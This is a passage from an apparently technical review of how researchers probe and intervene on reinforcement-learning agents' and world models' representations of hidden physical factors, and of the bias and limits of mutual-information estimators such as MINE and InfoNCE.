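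*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) shows that this difference can matter in practice. One experiment tested LeWorldModel (LeWM), a world model, which is a network that learns to predict how its own representation will change after each action. The task was CartPole, in which a controller moves a cart to swing a pole upright and balance it. LeWM received the full physical state after it had passed through zero to three fixed layers, which scrambled the coordinates without losing information, so all four versions of the input had the same MI with the state. A planner using LeWM solved the task with zero layers or one, but failed with two or three.

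The right probe therefore depends on the question. To find out whether a network has kept any information about mass, a researcher should use the strongest probe that still does well on new episodes. To find out whether the agent could readily use that information, the researcher should use a probe about as powerful as the layers that take the representation as input. A linear probe is a fair match if a single linear layer then chooses the action, but it is too weak if several more layers follow. In either case, a low score shows only that this kind of probe failed to decode mass.

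### Robot hands and Atari games

OpenAI (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, probed an agent that turned a block in a robot hand. During training, the simulator varied the block's size and other physical properties between episodes. The agent had an LSTM memory and did not receive the block's size as an input. After 5 seconds of simulated handling, a predictor trained on the memory correctly classified the block as larger or smaller than average 80% of the time. If larger and smaller blocks were equally common, the memory carried at least 0.28 bits of information about which kind the agent was handling.

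The follow-up, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), extended the analysis to several of the simulator's randomised properties, with a separate predictor for each. This approach suits an agent trained on varied physics, because the properties are hidden from the agent and adapting to them could help it.

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) introduced a benchmark based on probing in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*. An Atari console stores the state of a game in 128 bytes of memory. For 22 games, the researchers used commented versions of the code to identify which bytes held quantities such as the ball's position in Pong or the time left in Boxing. They then trained a linear classifier to predict each of these bytes from a frozen network's 256 activations. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall and ranges from 0 to 1.

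Most of the networks the paper compared were image encoders, not agents, because they learned from recorded frames and never chose an action. A network with random weights had an average F1 of 0.44, the paper's own method, ST-DIM, scored 0.68, and an encoder trained directly on the correct labels scored 0.82. ST-DIM trains the encoder to match patches of one frame with the next frame, using a contrastive objective related to the MI bounds above.

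Results on Boxing show the benefit of testing each factor separately. An earlier contrastive method, CPC, scored 0.79 on the clock but at most 0.19 on any of the boxers' coordinates. The clock is enough to tell frames apart, so training gave the encoder little pressure to represent anything else. A classifier that compares whole frames would score very well here, but separate probes show that the encoder captured little about the boxers. ST-DIM scored 0.92 on the clock and between 0.37 and 0.56 on the coordinates.

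Anand and colleagues also probed agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. These agents averaged 0.27, compared with 0.38 for a random network on the same data, and scored below the random network in 20 of the 22 games.

These F1 scores don't show that the agents encoded less information about the games than a random network. In Pong, the PPO agent's F1 was only 0.09, but it averaged 21 points, the maximum possible, and an agent can't win every point without responding to the ball. The probe had to predict the exact value of a byte with up to 256 values, so a prediction that was off by one pixel counted as wrong. Playing Pong well mainly requires responding to whether the ball is above or below the paddle. A linear probe that predicted the difference in height between the two, or that gave credit for near misses, might have scored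 much higher.

In Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, the agent never scored a point. Its F1 was 0.07, compared with 0.68 for the random network. Training plausibly did make the game's state harder to decode in this case. Anand and colleagues describe the results on agents as preliminary.

### World models in 2026

Much of the recent probing concerns world models, some of which belong to agents. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 are reinforcement-learning agents that use reward to learn a world model and a way of choosing actions together. LeWM is only a world model, trained without reward on recorded images and actions. A separate planner uses its predictions to search for actions whose results are close to a goal.

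Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider probed all three on CartPole and two other simple tasks, a swinging pendulum and a two-jointed arm. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers to predict each physical quantity and tested it on separate episodes. They reported its average error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled values. Errors were mostly between 0% and 7% for positions and angles, and between 3% and 22% for velocities.

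One image shows where the pole is but not how fast it is moving, so velocity is a hidden factor for a system that sees images. The velocity errors on CartPole show how much this matters:

| Input | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| True physical state | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Images over several time steps | 9.5% | 11.5% | 10.2% |
| One image at a time | Not tested | 130.6% | 130.4% |

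With a single image, the probes did worse than the control, probably because they had learned patterns in their training episodes that didn't hold in new ones. With several images, all three systems represented velocity, though much less precisely than when they received it directly. Averaging over positions and velocities would have made these differences harder to see.

The same researchers used simulated examples to show two limits of probes. In the first, they encoded the physical state with an invertible nonlinear function. Linear probes did badly, while nonlinear ones had an $R^2$ of 1. In the second, they left the state unchanged and added noise to the model's predictions of what would happen next. Both kinds of probe still had an $R^2$ of 1, but the planner earned less reward, which shows that a model can encode the present state perfectly and still be bad at predicting the future.

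Switching between linear and nonlinear probes can even reverse the ranking of two models. In *Fast LeWorldModel*, Gao and Xu (2026) modified LeWM to predict the results of whole action sequences at once. Both versions are world models that need a separate planner. Gao and Xu tested them on PushT, in which an agent pushes a block into position. The table gives each probe's mean squared error.

| Factor | LeWM, linear | Fast-LeWM, linear | LeWM, MLP | Fast-LeWM, MLP |
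|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's location | 0.052 | 0.048 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Block's location | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Block's angle | 0.187 | 0.314 | 0.021 | 0.009 |

A linear probe decodes location almost equally well from the two models. For the block's angle, LeWM is clearly better with a linear probe, but Fast-LeWM is clearly better with an MLP. Someone who follows Pimentel and colleagues would conclude that Fast-LeWM has more information about the angle, while someone interested in what a simple decoder can use would prefer LeWM. Task performance doesn't favor either model, since both reached 96% success on this task in the main comparison. Because the ranking for angle depends on the probe, it is hard to justify reporting only one kind.

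*PhyLatent* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) also builds on LeWM. It adds several training objectives, one of which trains the representation to predict physical quantities taken from the simulator. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, a linear ridge probe recovered the physical state from PhyLatent's representation with an $R^2$ of 0.874, compared with 0.744 for LeWM. Planning succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 70% for LeWM.

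PhyLatent was trained to make related physical quantities easy to predict, so its better score on a similar probe test is unsurprising and isn't independent confirmation that the method works. The score confirms that the training did what it was designed to do, but not that the model learned the physics on its own or that the easier decoding caused the better planning.

When the factors were scored separately, $R^2$ for the position and orientation of the arm's tip rose from 0.654 to 0.982, but $R^2$ for the cube rose only from 0.779 to 0.789. The overall improvement is therefore weak evidence that PhyLatent represents the cube better, even though the task was to move it.

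Zeng and colleagues also varied how much data the probe was trained on. With 5% of the training data, a probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.836 on PhyLatent, higher than LeWM's score with all the data. With 1%, the scores were 0.610 for PhyLatent and 0.268 for LeWM. If a probe needs only a few examples, the factor is probably encoded in a way that is easy to read, which a single final score would not show.

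Designers sometimes value other properties of a representation more than easy decoding. *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control* (Kosova and Croce, 2026) compares two video encoders with the same architecture, both trained on recordings of a simulated walking robot. Neither encoder is an agent. One learned to reconstruct the images, and the other to predict the representation of hidden parts of the video. A linear probe recovered the robot's physical state with an average $R^2$ of 0.78 from the reconstruction encoder and 0.47 from the prediction encoder.

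For each encoder, Kosova and Croce then trained a network to predict the next representation from the current one, and applied it repeatedly to its own output. One-step errors were similar. Over a longer sequence, errors grew to an average of 8.0 times their one-step level for the reconstructing encoder and 6.5 times for the predictive one. The predictive encoder was also less sensitive to visual noise. It may have discarded physical detail to gain these advantages. But they used only linear probes, so the encoder may instead have stored some of that detail in a nonlinear form, as Fast-LeWM seems to do with the block's angle.

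### The memory of a flight agent

Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, probed an agent that needs memory to succeed. It steers a simulated drone across a 20-metre-wide square containing ten other moving aircraft. It observes at most the three nearest, and these observations are often out of date or missing. It sees the direction and distance to its destination for five time steps, then not for the next 40. An agent without memory succeeded only about 10% of the time, even with just three other aircraft.

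The researchers used PPO to train an agent with an LSTM of 64 memory units. They fitted a ridge probe for each quantity on 250 simulated flights and tested it on 250 others. They scored each probe as one minus the squared error on standardised values, which is essentially $R^2$.

| Quantity predicted from the memory | Score |
|---|---|
| Drone's own position | 0.80 to 0.86 |
| Distance to the nearest aircraft | 0.72 |
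| Position and distance 10 steps earlier | 0.72 to 0.84 |
| Position and distance 30 steps earlier | 0.55 to 0.64 |
| Distance to the nearest aircraft 10 steps later | 0.70 |
| Distance to the nearest aircraft 30 steps later | 0.69 |
| Agent's next action | 0.91 |

The high score for the next action is expected, because the agent computes its action from this memory. The drone's own position isn't a hidden factor either, because the agent observes the drone's distances from the edges of the area, which are enough to work out where it is.

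Conrad and colleagues interpret the scores for earlier time steps as a memory that gradually fades. This is plausible, but the scores alone are weak evidence for it. The drone flies at 1.5 metres per second and each step lasts a tenth of a second, so it travels at most 1.5 metres in 10 steps and 4.5 metres in 30. A probe that could read only the current position could therefore predict earlier positions fairly well, and its predictions would also get worse the further back the step. Training the same probe on the current observation alone could separate the two explanations by showing how much the memory adds.

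The study mainly tested what happens when another controller briefly takes over the steering. After the agent regained control, probes generally recovered less information from its memory than in matching uninterrupted flights. The largest and most consistent drops were for the agent's own actions and for past quantities, which, unlike its current surroundings, the agent cannot observe again.

A probe's score can drop because the memory has lost the information, or because the memory now encodes it differently and a probe trained on normal flights misreads it. Conrad and colleagues tried to allow for the second possibility by correcting for the shift and by fitting separate probes to the interrupted flights. They still caution that lower decodability doesn't necessarily mean the information is gone, and they recommend repeating the test with nonlinear probes. A linear probe is also less powerful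 than the agent's own decoding, because the agent passes the memory through another layer of 64 units before choosing an action.

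## Testing by intervention whether the agent uses a factor

A probe's score can't show whether an agent acts on the information the probe detects. Suppose two agents have identical networks except for the last layer, which chooses how hard to push the ball. In the first agent, this layer increases the push when the memory indicates a heavy ball. In the second, the layer's weights cancel out all the information about mass in the memory. Only the first agent uses the mass, but if a researcher feeds both agents the same recorded histories, their memories will be identical, and so will their mutual information with the mass, their critic accuracy and their probe scores.

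Some researchers therefore hold that no score computed from recorded activations shows that a factor guides behaviour. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) makes this point about probes, which can detect information but can't show whether the network uses it. Unused information could also be one reason critic accuracy showed no clear link with performance in SEGAR.

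Alternatively, a researcher can intervene by changing the activations while keeping the observation the same, then letting the rest of the network run and checking whether the action changes. For the ball, the researcher can also predict the size of the change. The right push $J$ is proportional to the mass, so an agent that uses mass should push twice as hard if the researcher makes its memory indicate a ball twice as heavy.

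### Freezing or wiping the memory

The crudest intervention removes everything the agent has remembered:

1. Run the trained agent normally and record its memory at every step.
2. Average the recorded memories.
3. Run the agent again, but at each step replace the memory carried over from the previous step with this average. The current observation still enters the network as usual.
4. Compare the success rates.

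If success falls, the agent was using something from earlier steps. If it doesn't, the current observation was enough, no matter how much a probe can read from the memory. The control is an agent whose task doesn't require memory. If the same replacement doesn't lower that agent's success, the replacement probably doesn't break networks by itself.

*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) applied this test to agents with LSTM memory that controlled a simulated robot arm, either Fetch or Jaco. The arm had to reach a target that the agent saw through a camera. Some agents were trained with domain randomisation, which here meant random colours and textures on everything except the target. Some agents, with or without this training, also received readings from the arm's joints. The table gives the share of targets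 reached.

| Robot | Randomised visuals | Joint readings | Normal memory | Constant memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | No | No | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Fetch | No | Yes | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Fetch | Yes | No | 0.983 | 0.658 |
| Fetch | Yes | Yes | 0.997 | 0.838 |
| Jaco | No | No | 0.995 | 0.919 |
| Jaco | No | Yes | 0.995 | 0.943 |
| Jaco | Yes | No | 0.650 | 0.422 |
| Jaco | Yes | Yes | 0.991 | 0.746 |

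The Fetch agent in the first row lost about one target in 80, so it hardly needed its memory. The agents trained on randomised visuals lost between 0.16 and 0.33, even though the test used the simulator's plain visuals.

Dai and colleagues randomised the visuals and the starting positions but not the dynamics, so this experiment doesn't concern hidden physical factors such as mass or friction. The agents may have used their memory to combine several confusing views of the arm and the target, but the test can't confirm this because it removes the whole memory.

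An agent's reliance on memory does not show that training shaped the memory. For nearly all the agents, restoring the recurrent layer's original random weights did little harm. This fits the "reservoir effect" that Mikulik and colleagues described in untrained networks.

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, OpenAI varied physical factors between simulated trials, including gravity and the cube's size and mass. In each of 10,000 trials, the agent had to flip the cube 50 times. Its time per flip fell by roughly 1.6 seconds during a trial, to about 4 seconds. When the researchers wiped its memory after the 10th and 30th flips, the next flip took significantly longer, and then the agent sped up again.

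The slowdown was smaller than at the start of a trial, probably because the cube was already in a good position in the hand. But wiping the memory erases any record of recent movements as well as any estimate of the physics, so the slowdown alone doesn't show that the agent was using such an estimate.

In a second test in the same work, the researchers left the memory intact and drew new physical properties from the same distribution. An agent that ignored the physics of its particular trial should be about as fast afterwards as before, on average. Instead, flips became slower for a while. The agent also dropped the cube or otherwise failed more often than after a memory wipe, which suggests that outdated information about the physics was worse than none.

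This is good evidence that the agent's memory carried information about physics that affected its behaviour, but it doesn't show which factor mattered. Predictors trained on the memory classified the cube as larger or smaller than average with over 80% accuracy, compared with only 50% to 60% for mass. The researchers suggest that size matters more to the task, which is plausible, but they didn't change the memory's information about size and mass separately.

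### Shifting an activation along a probe's direction

A linear probe gives a way to target one factor, because its weights $w$ define a direction in the space of activations. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a change in mass, $\Delta$, such as 1 kilogram.
2. Replace the activations $z$ with $z' = z + \Delta\, w/\lVert w\rVert^2$, which is the smallest edit that raises the probe's prediction by exactly $\Delta$.
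3. Run the rest of the network on the same observation and record the push.
4. Repeat with a shift of the same length in a random direction.

If the agent uses this code for mass, the push should rise with positive shifts and fall with negative ones, roughly in proportion to the decoded mass. The random shift is necessary because any large enough edit can change what a network does. With 64 activations, a shift in a random direction typically changes the decoded mass by only about an eighth as much as a shift of the same size along the probe's direction.

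However, a random direction can be too weak a control, because activations often vary mainly along a few directions and later layers may hardly respond to the others. A stricter control is a shift of the same length along the direction for another factor that shouldn't affect the push, such as the ball's colour.

Shifting activations along the probe's direction can also give a misleading result. Suppose one activation equals the mass plus noise, and a second equals the noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so $w = (1, -1)$, and raising the decoded mass by 1 means adding 0.5 to the first activation and subtracting 0.5 from the second. If the agent's next layer takes only the second activation as input, the action will change, even though that activation carries no information about mass by itself. A researcher can avoid this particular mistake by shifting along the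 difference between the average activations for heavy and light balls. In this example the noise averages out, so only the first activation changes.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) paired a probe with activation edits. Each task used a hidden automaton, a simple machine that moves between a few states as symbols arrive. The agent chose about half of the symbols, and the environment drew the others at random. The agent earned a reward only if the machine finished in an accepting state, for example, when the last three symbols were 101. The agent saw every symbol but never the machine's state.

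Allchin shifted the agent's activations along the direction that a linear probe associated with a different state, then checked whether the agent's preferred symbol changed to the one the machine's rules predicted.

| Agents | Predicted change after the probe's shift | After a random shift of equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trained with an extra loss to install the state | 32% to 68% of cases | 0% to 21% |
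| Five trained on reward alone, on the 101 task | 4% to 47% | 4% to 7% |

The extra loss added a prediction task to training so that the network would encode the state. The agents trained with this loss clearly used the decoded direction. Of the five trained on reward alone, three responded more to the probe's shift than to a random shift, and two did not. Yet probes could decode the state well on this task, with an average accuracy 0.65 above that of always guessing the most common state, so a good probe score didn't show whether a particular agent used the state. An automaton's states are abstract, so this study supports the method but provides no evidence about physical factors.

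Edits have also worked on agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers used probes to find vectors for what the agent planned to do at each square. They added the vector for "never" to squares on a short route and a vector for a direction, such as "down", to another square. This changed the agent's plan and its later behaviour. They compared these edits with edits that used vectors of similar length from random probes. Again, the edits targeted a plan, not a hidden property such as a box's weight.

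### Transplanting a memory

A shift along one direction works only if the network encodes the factor in a roughly linear way. If it uses unrelated patterns for light and heavy balls, a researcher can instead insert a whole memory from another episode:

1. Run a donor episode with a heavy ball and save the agent's memory after a few test pushes.
2. Run a recipient episode with a light ball, keeping the ball, goal and sand in the same places.
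3. Just before the main push, replace the recipient's memory with the donor's.
4. Measure the push.

If the agent relies on its memory of mass, a memory transplanted from an episode with a heavier ball should make it push the light ball too hard and overshoot the goal. The control is a memory transplanted from another episode with a light ball, which replaces the same amount of memory but should leave the push unchanged. If both transplants change the push by similar amounts, the cause is probably something other than mass.

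A useful score is the share of the difference between donor and recipient that the transplant carries over:

$$\frac{J_{\text{transplant}} - J_{\text{recipient}}}{J_{\text{donor}} - J_{\text{recipient}}}$$

This is 0 if the transplant has no effect and 1 if the agent pushes exactly as it would have pushed the heavy ball. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) makes a similar comparison for large networks that control robots, measuring how far the robot's whole trajectory shifts. The original and altered runs use the same random noise, so chance can't account for the difference.

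In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) transplanted memories between agents that sensed only their own movement, yet reached their goal in unfamiliar houses 95% of the time. After one agent had finished a journey, the researchers gave its memory to a second agent, which then made the same journey far more efficiently than without the transplant. The transplant also made the second agent more efficient in the opposite direction. The second agent usually skipped the first agent's detours, so it wasn't just replaying a list of moves. The hidden information was the layout of the house, which is physical in a sense, but the test didn't involve mass, friction or gravity.

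The closest match to the ball is in *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026). Their system, SCOUT, controls a robot that handles objects with hidden physical properties. It stores what it has learned about an object in a vector called a belief, although this isn't a probability distribution like the beliefs described earlier. One network uses the vector to predict what an action will do, and another uses it to choose actions. After each attempt, SCOUT adjusts the vector to reduce its prediction error, while the networks' weights stay fixed.

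In one test, the hidden property was whether a door opens by pushing or pulling, and on the left or the right. A closed door looks the same in all four cases. Li and colleagues let SCOUT adapt its belief to one door after three failed attempts, then used that belief for a door with a different shape that opened the same way. For 236 such pairs, they measured how many of the policy's 100 most heavily weighted proposals matched the second door's way of opening.

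| Belief used on the second door | Correct proposals |
|---|---|
| Starting belief, not adapted | 0.26 |
| Adapted to the second door itself | 0.89 |
| Adapted to another door that opens the same way | 0.91 |

Chance is 0.25. The result for the unadapted belief shows that the closed door gave almost no clue to how it opened, so the information had to come from the transplanted vector. This is strong evidence that the policy uses the vector's information about a hidden physical property. A transplant from a door that opens differently would complete the test. If the policy then pushed a door it should pull, it would be following the transplanted belief even when that belief was wrong.

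Li and colleagues also studied bars with a hidden centre of mass, but they only decoded the centre of mass from the belief and didn't transplant it. A nonlinear probe predicted it with an $R^2$ of 0.982 when the robot had to pick up the bar and 0.965 when it had to push it. They took each belief at the moment of a successful action and excluded failed trials, which probably favoured accurate beliefs. SCOUT needed an average of 2.83 attempts to pick up a bar, while a similar policy without a belief needed 4.96. This suggests that the belief helps, but the comparison is between two separately trained networks and doesn't isolate the effect of the information about centre of mass.

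SCOUT also learned its policy by imitating correct actions rather than from reward. Of the experiments above, only the robot-hand experiment tested a reward-trained agent with hidden properties such as mass and gravity, and its intervention erased everything at once. None of the experiments changed only a reward-trained agent's encoding of mass or friction and measured the effect on its actions.

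### Strange states, duplicate codes and cost

Researchers who prefer scores can object that an edit may put the network into a state it never normally reaches. For example, the agent's memory might record that a gentle push sent the ball a long way, and an edit might then make the same memory indicate that the ball is heavy. No real episode would produce this combination, so the agent's response may be a poor guide to how it normally acts.

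This is why Dai and colleagues replaced the memory with its average instead of zeros. A network might have learned to depend on a constant value in its memory, and zeros could then disrupt it even if it made no other use of the memory. But an average can also be a value the network never produces. If a unit is always at −1 for light balls and 1 for heavy ones, its average is 0. Transplants are safer because the network did produce the donor's memory, though that memory may never have occurred with the recipient's observation. Random shifts and transplants with matched physics help detect such disruption but don't rule it out.

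An intervention may also have little or no effect even when the agent relies on the mass. For example, a network might store the mass in three places and act on the median, so changing any one copy would do little or nothing. If it acted on the average of two copies, changing one would produce half the expected effect. A recurrent agent might also correct an edited memory at the next step by estimating the mass again from new images.

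Testing for duplicate units takes a lot of work because a memory of 64 units has 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples. When Dai and colleagues switched off the channels of their image-processing layers one at a time, the Fetch agents barely changed, which could mean that other channels did the same job or that the task was easy.

The effect of an edit can also depend on which layer is edited. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studied language models that had learned a board game by reinforcement learning. Whose turn it was remained perfectly decodable, but shifting the activations along the middle layers' turn direction didn't by itself determine the move. Information about the board became decisive only in later layers. A null result is therefore evidence only about the layer and direction tested, and the agent may still use the same information elsewhere.

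Finally, using scores to decide where to intervene takes less computation than trying edits. A researcher can test every layer for every factor on one set of recordings, whereas each new edit requires running at least part of the network again, and often a new episode in the simulator. A score can also show that an edit would be pointless. One of Allchin's tasks was based on the check digits on product barcodes. The network could represent the hidden state when trained to do so directly, but the probe performed at chance on the agent trained by reward, so it gave no useful direction for an edit.

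Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, showed that the two approaches can work well together. Their agent usually needed about 250 steps to settle on the best route through a new maze. When they started it with a memory recorded after it had solved that maze, it needed about 50. They used correlations between recorded memories and routes to find the parts of the memory most closely related to the agent's behaviour. When they replaced everything except those parts with random noise, the agent still needed about 50 steps. When they replaced only those parts with noise, it needed about 250 again.

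## How biased the estimates are, and whether agents can still be compared

Suppose MINE gives 3 bits for one agent's memory and 2 bits for another's. The first agent may have more information about the ball, or the estimator may have made a larger error on the second. An estimator that was always 30% too low would still rank the two agents correctly, so the size of the error matters less for comparing agents than whether it is similar for both.

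### Four ways an estimate goes wrong

If a ball is equally likely to be on any of 100 squares, and an agent's activations show exactly which one, the true MI between the activations and the ball's position is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats. A MINE estimate can miss this value in four ways.

If the critic is too weak, the estimate is too low, because the Donsker-Varadhan bound equals the MI only for the best possible critic. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) reports this problem on spiral-shaped data, where a critic with layers of 256 units gave much better estimates than one with layers of 16.

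If the researcher evaluates the critic on the same pairs that trained it, the estimate can be too high, because the critic can memorise them. In one of Abdelaleem and colleagues' tests, each pair consisted of two vectors of 500 numbers with a true MI of 4 bits, and the critic had few pairs to learn from. Its estimate on those pairs rose past 4 bits with no visible change there. On new pairs, the estimate rose for a while and then collapsed.

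Taking the logarithm of a sample average also pushes the estimate up on average. MINE subtracts the logarithm of the average of $e^T$ over shuffled pairs. In the example, the best critic gives matching pairs $e^T = 100$ and all others roughly 0, so 1,000 shuffled pairs contain about 10 matches and the average is about 1. If a sample contains 5 matches, the average is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.69 nats too high, while 15 matches make the average 1.5 and the estimate only 0.41 nats too low. Over many samples, the estimate is about 0.05 nats too high on average. Because of this effect, an instance of Jensen's inequality, the values MINE computes from samples are neither upper nor lower bounds on MI, as *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* points out.

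Finally, the estimate gets noisier as the true MI rises. With 10,000 squares instead of 100, the MI is 9.2 nats, and only one shuffled pair in 10,000 matches. A sample of 1,000 shuffled pairs then has a 90% chance of containing no match at all, and the estimate comes out far too high. To see how this grows in general, write $r = p/q$ for the density ratio, which is what $e^T$ equals for the best critic. Its variance over shuffled pairs is

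$$\mathbb{E}_q[r^2] - 1 = \mathbb{E}_p[r] - 1 \ge e^{I} - 1$$

The last step uses Jensen's inequality again, since the average of $\ln r$ over true pairs is the MI. Keeping the standard deviation of the sample average at 0.1 takes about 10,000 shuffled pairs for 100 squares and a million for 10,000 squares. This is why the variance of MINE grows exponentially with the true MI, as Song and Ermon showed in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (2019).

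### Why no method can guarantee much more than log N

A better formula can reduce the noise, but McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that any method that must work for all distributions has a limit. Their argument about the Donsker-Varadhan bound starts from the best case, in which the critic gives each of $N$ true pairs its maximum score, $F$, and each of $N$ shuffled pairs 0. The estimate is then $F$, which can be arbitrarily large.

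However, an event with probability $1/N$ has at least a one-in-four chance of never appearing in $N$ draws. The researcher therefore can't rule out that one shuffled pair in $N$ would also score $F$. If so, the true average of $e^T$ is at least $e^F/N$, so the second term of the bound is at least $F - \ln N$ and the bound is at most $\ln N$. A method guaranteed to stay below the true MI 99% of the time has to allow for this case.

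The proof for other methods uses a mixture of the shuffled distribution $q$ and a small share, $1/N$, of the true distribution $p$. The divergence from $p$ to this mixture is at most $\ln N$, because the mixture gives every pair at least $1/N$ of its probability under $p$. With a probability of at least one in four, $N$ draws from the mixture contain nothing from $p$ and look exactly like draws from $q$. A method that gave estimates much larger than $\ln N$ for $q$ would therefore too often do the same for the mixture, where they would be wrong.

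For MI itself, McAllester and Stratos proved a slightly looser limit. If a method's output is below the true MI at least 99% of the time for every distribution, then with probability at least 96% its output is no more than $2\ln N + 5$ nats. With 10,000 samples, that is 23.4 nats. For methods that estimate the divergence from $N$ true and $N$ shuffled pairs, the limit is $\ln N$, or 9.2 nats for the same $N$. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) expresses the limit as a sample size. Guaranteeing that the MI is at least $I$ nats requires about $e^I$ samples, which is 22,000 for 10 nats and almost half a billion for 20.

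McAllester and Stratos also found a mistake in the sample-size guarantee that Belghazi and colleagues gave for MINE. The required number of samples grows exponentially, not polynomially, with the largest score the critic can output.

The KSG formula imposes a similar ceiling. At least $k-1$ other pairs lie closer than $r_i$ in both spaces, so $n_z+1$ and $n_f+1$ are both at least $k$, and the estimate can't exceed $\psi(N)-\psi(k)$. For 1,000 pairs, the ceiling is 6.0 nats with $k=3$ and 7.5 nats with $k=1$.

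These limits hardly matter for a single coarse factor. A mass that is either light or heavy has at most 0.69 nats of MI with any other variable. Even in the 100-step T-Maze, the maximum MI was 5.3 nats, below the limit of 9.2 nats for the 10,000 pairs used there. The limits do matter if the critic receives the precise positions and velocities of several balls at once, because the MI can then easily reach tens of nats.

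A simulator also offers a way around these limits, because the researcher often knows more than a distribution-free method assumes. McAllester and Stratos show that the cross-entropy upper bound on entropy doesn't suffer from them. They suggest estimating MI as the difference between two entropies, each estimated with a cross-entropy, although the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on MI. If the simulator draws the masses, the researcher knows $H(F)$ exactly and only has to measure the probe's cross-entropy, so the Barber-Agakov bound is a true lower bound.

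For example, suppose a scene contains 100 balls, each independently light or heavy with equal probability, and a probe predicts each mass with 99% confidence and 99% accuracy. The masses have 100 bits of entropy and the probe's cross-entropy is about 8 bits, so the MI is at least 92 bits. A test on 1,000 episodes can confirm this, although $\ln 1000$ is only 10 bits. The method doesn't work as well for position and velocity, because their entropy depends on how the agent moves and isn't known in advance.

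### InfoNCE and the size of the batch

InfoNCE, the objective behind the contrastive method CPC, is much less noisy than MINE but has a lower ceiling. It takes a batch of $K$ true pairs and asks how well the critic's scores pick out, for each representation, its own factor value from the $K$ values in the batch:

$$I(Z;F) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln\frac{e^{T(z_i,f_i)}}{\frac1K\sum_{j}e^{T(z_i,f_j)}}\right]$$

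The true pair's own score is part of the sum in the denominator, so the fraction can't exceed $K$ and the estimate can't exceed $\ln K$. With batches of 1,024 pairs, the cap is 6.9 nats, or 10 bits. Two agents whose true mutual information is 8 and 10 nats will then look about equal.

InfoNCE also underestimates the true mutual information $I$ when $I$ is below the cap. Ryu and colleagues proved that, in nats, it can't exceed $I - \ln\left(1 + (e^I-1)/K\right)$, which is less than $I$ for every finite batch. The table gives this limit for the best possible critic.

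| True MI (nats) | Batch of 128 | Batch of 1,024 | Batch of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.65 | 3.95 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 4.58 | 5.67 | 5.98 |
| 8 | 4.81 | 6.64 | 7.83 |
| 10 | 4.85 | 6.89 | 9.15 |

With batches of 1,024, a true difference of 2 nats between two agents shows up in the estimates as about 0.25 nats, which ordinary variation between training runs could hide. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* notes that the best critic doesn't depend on the batch size, so a researcher can train the critic on small batches and evaluate it on large ones. However, the number of scores the critic must compute grows with the square of the batch size, from about a million at 1,024 to 268 million at 16,384.

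### Is the Jensen-Shannon version less biased than MINE?

Some researchers prefer the Jensen-Shannon estimator because they consider it less biased than MINE. Whether it is depends much more on the formula that converts the critic's scores into an estimate than on the loss used to train the critic. The Jensen-Shannon divergence itself can't exceed 0.69 nats, so a fair comparison requires an estimate of MI computed from the scores.

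Take the ball on 10,000 squares again, with a true MI of 9.2 nats, and suppose that training as a classifier has produced a perfect critic. With 1,000 true and 1,000 shuffled test pairs, four common formulas give very different results:

| Formula applied to the same scores | Result |
|---|---|
| MINE's bound | Far too high in 90% of samples |
| MINE-f's bound, after adding 1 to every score | 10.2 nats in 90% of samples, 0.2 in about 9%; correct on average |
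| MINE's bound with scores clipped to ±5 in the second term | About 13 nats, even with unlimited shuffled pairs |
| Average score over true pairs | 9.2 nats |

The second row is unbiased but useless in practice, because the only estimates anywhere near the average are the many that are a nat too high. The third row is SMILE, which Song and Ermon proposed to reduce MINE's variance. Clipping prevents rare matches from dominating the second term but makes that term too small. The last row is exact only because the critic is perfect, and an overconfident critic would give too high a value.

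Experiments support the same point. Dorent and colleagues note that SMILE's own code trains the critic with a Jensen-Shannon loss, so SMILE without clipping is a Jensen-Shannon critic evaluated in MINE's bound. *DEMI* compared unclipped SMILE with other estimators on images of handwritten digits and found that it had by far the most variance. The DEMI estimator, which averages the critic's scores over true pairs, was fairly well behaved.

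Ryu and colleagues point out that McAllester and Stratos's limit still applies when a researcher puts a Jensen-Shannon critic into one of these lower bounds, so the variance problem remains. A weaker version of the claim is reasonable, because Dorent and colleagues cite tests in which researchers trained critics with several losses and computed MI directly from the scores, and the Jensen-Shannon loss gave the best balance of bias and variance. That is a good reason to train the critic with this loss, provided the researcher also checks for overconfidence on new episodes.

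### What the estimators can do in 2026

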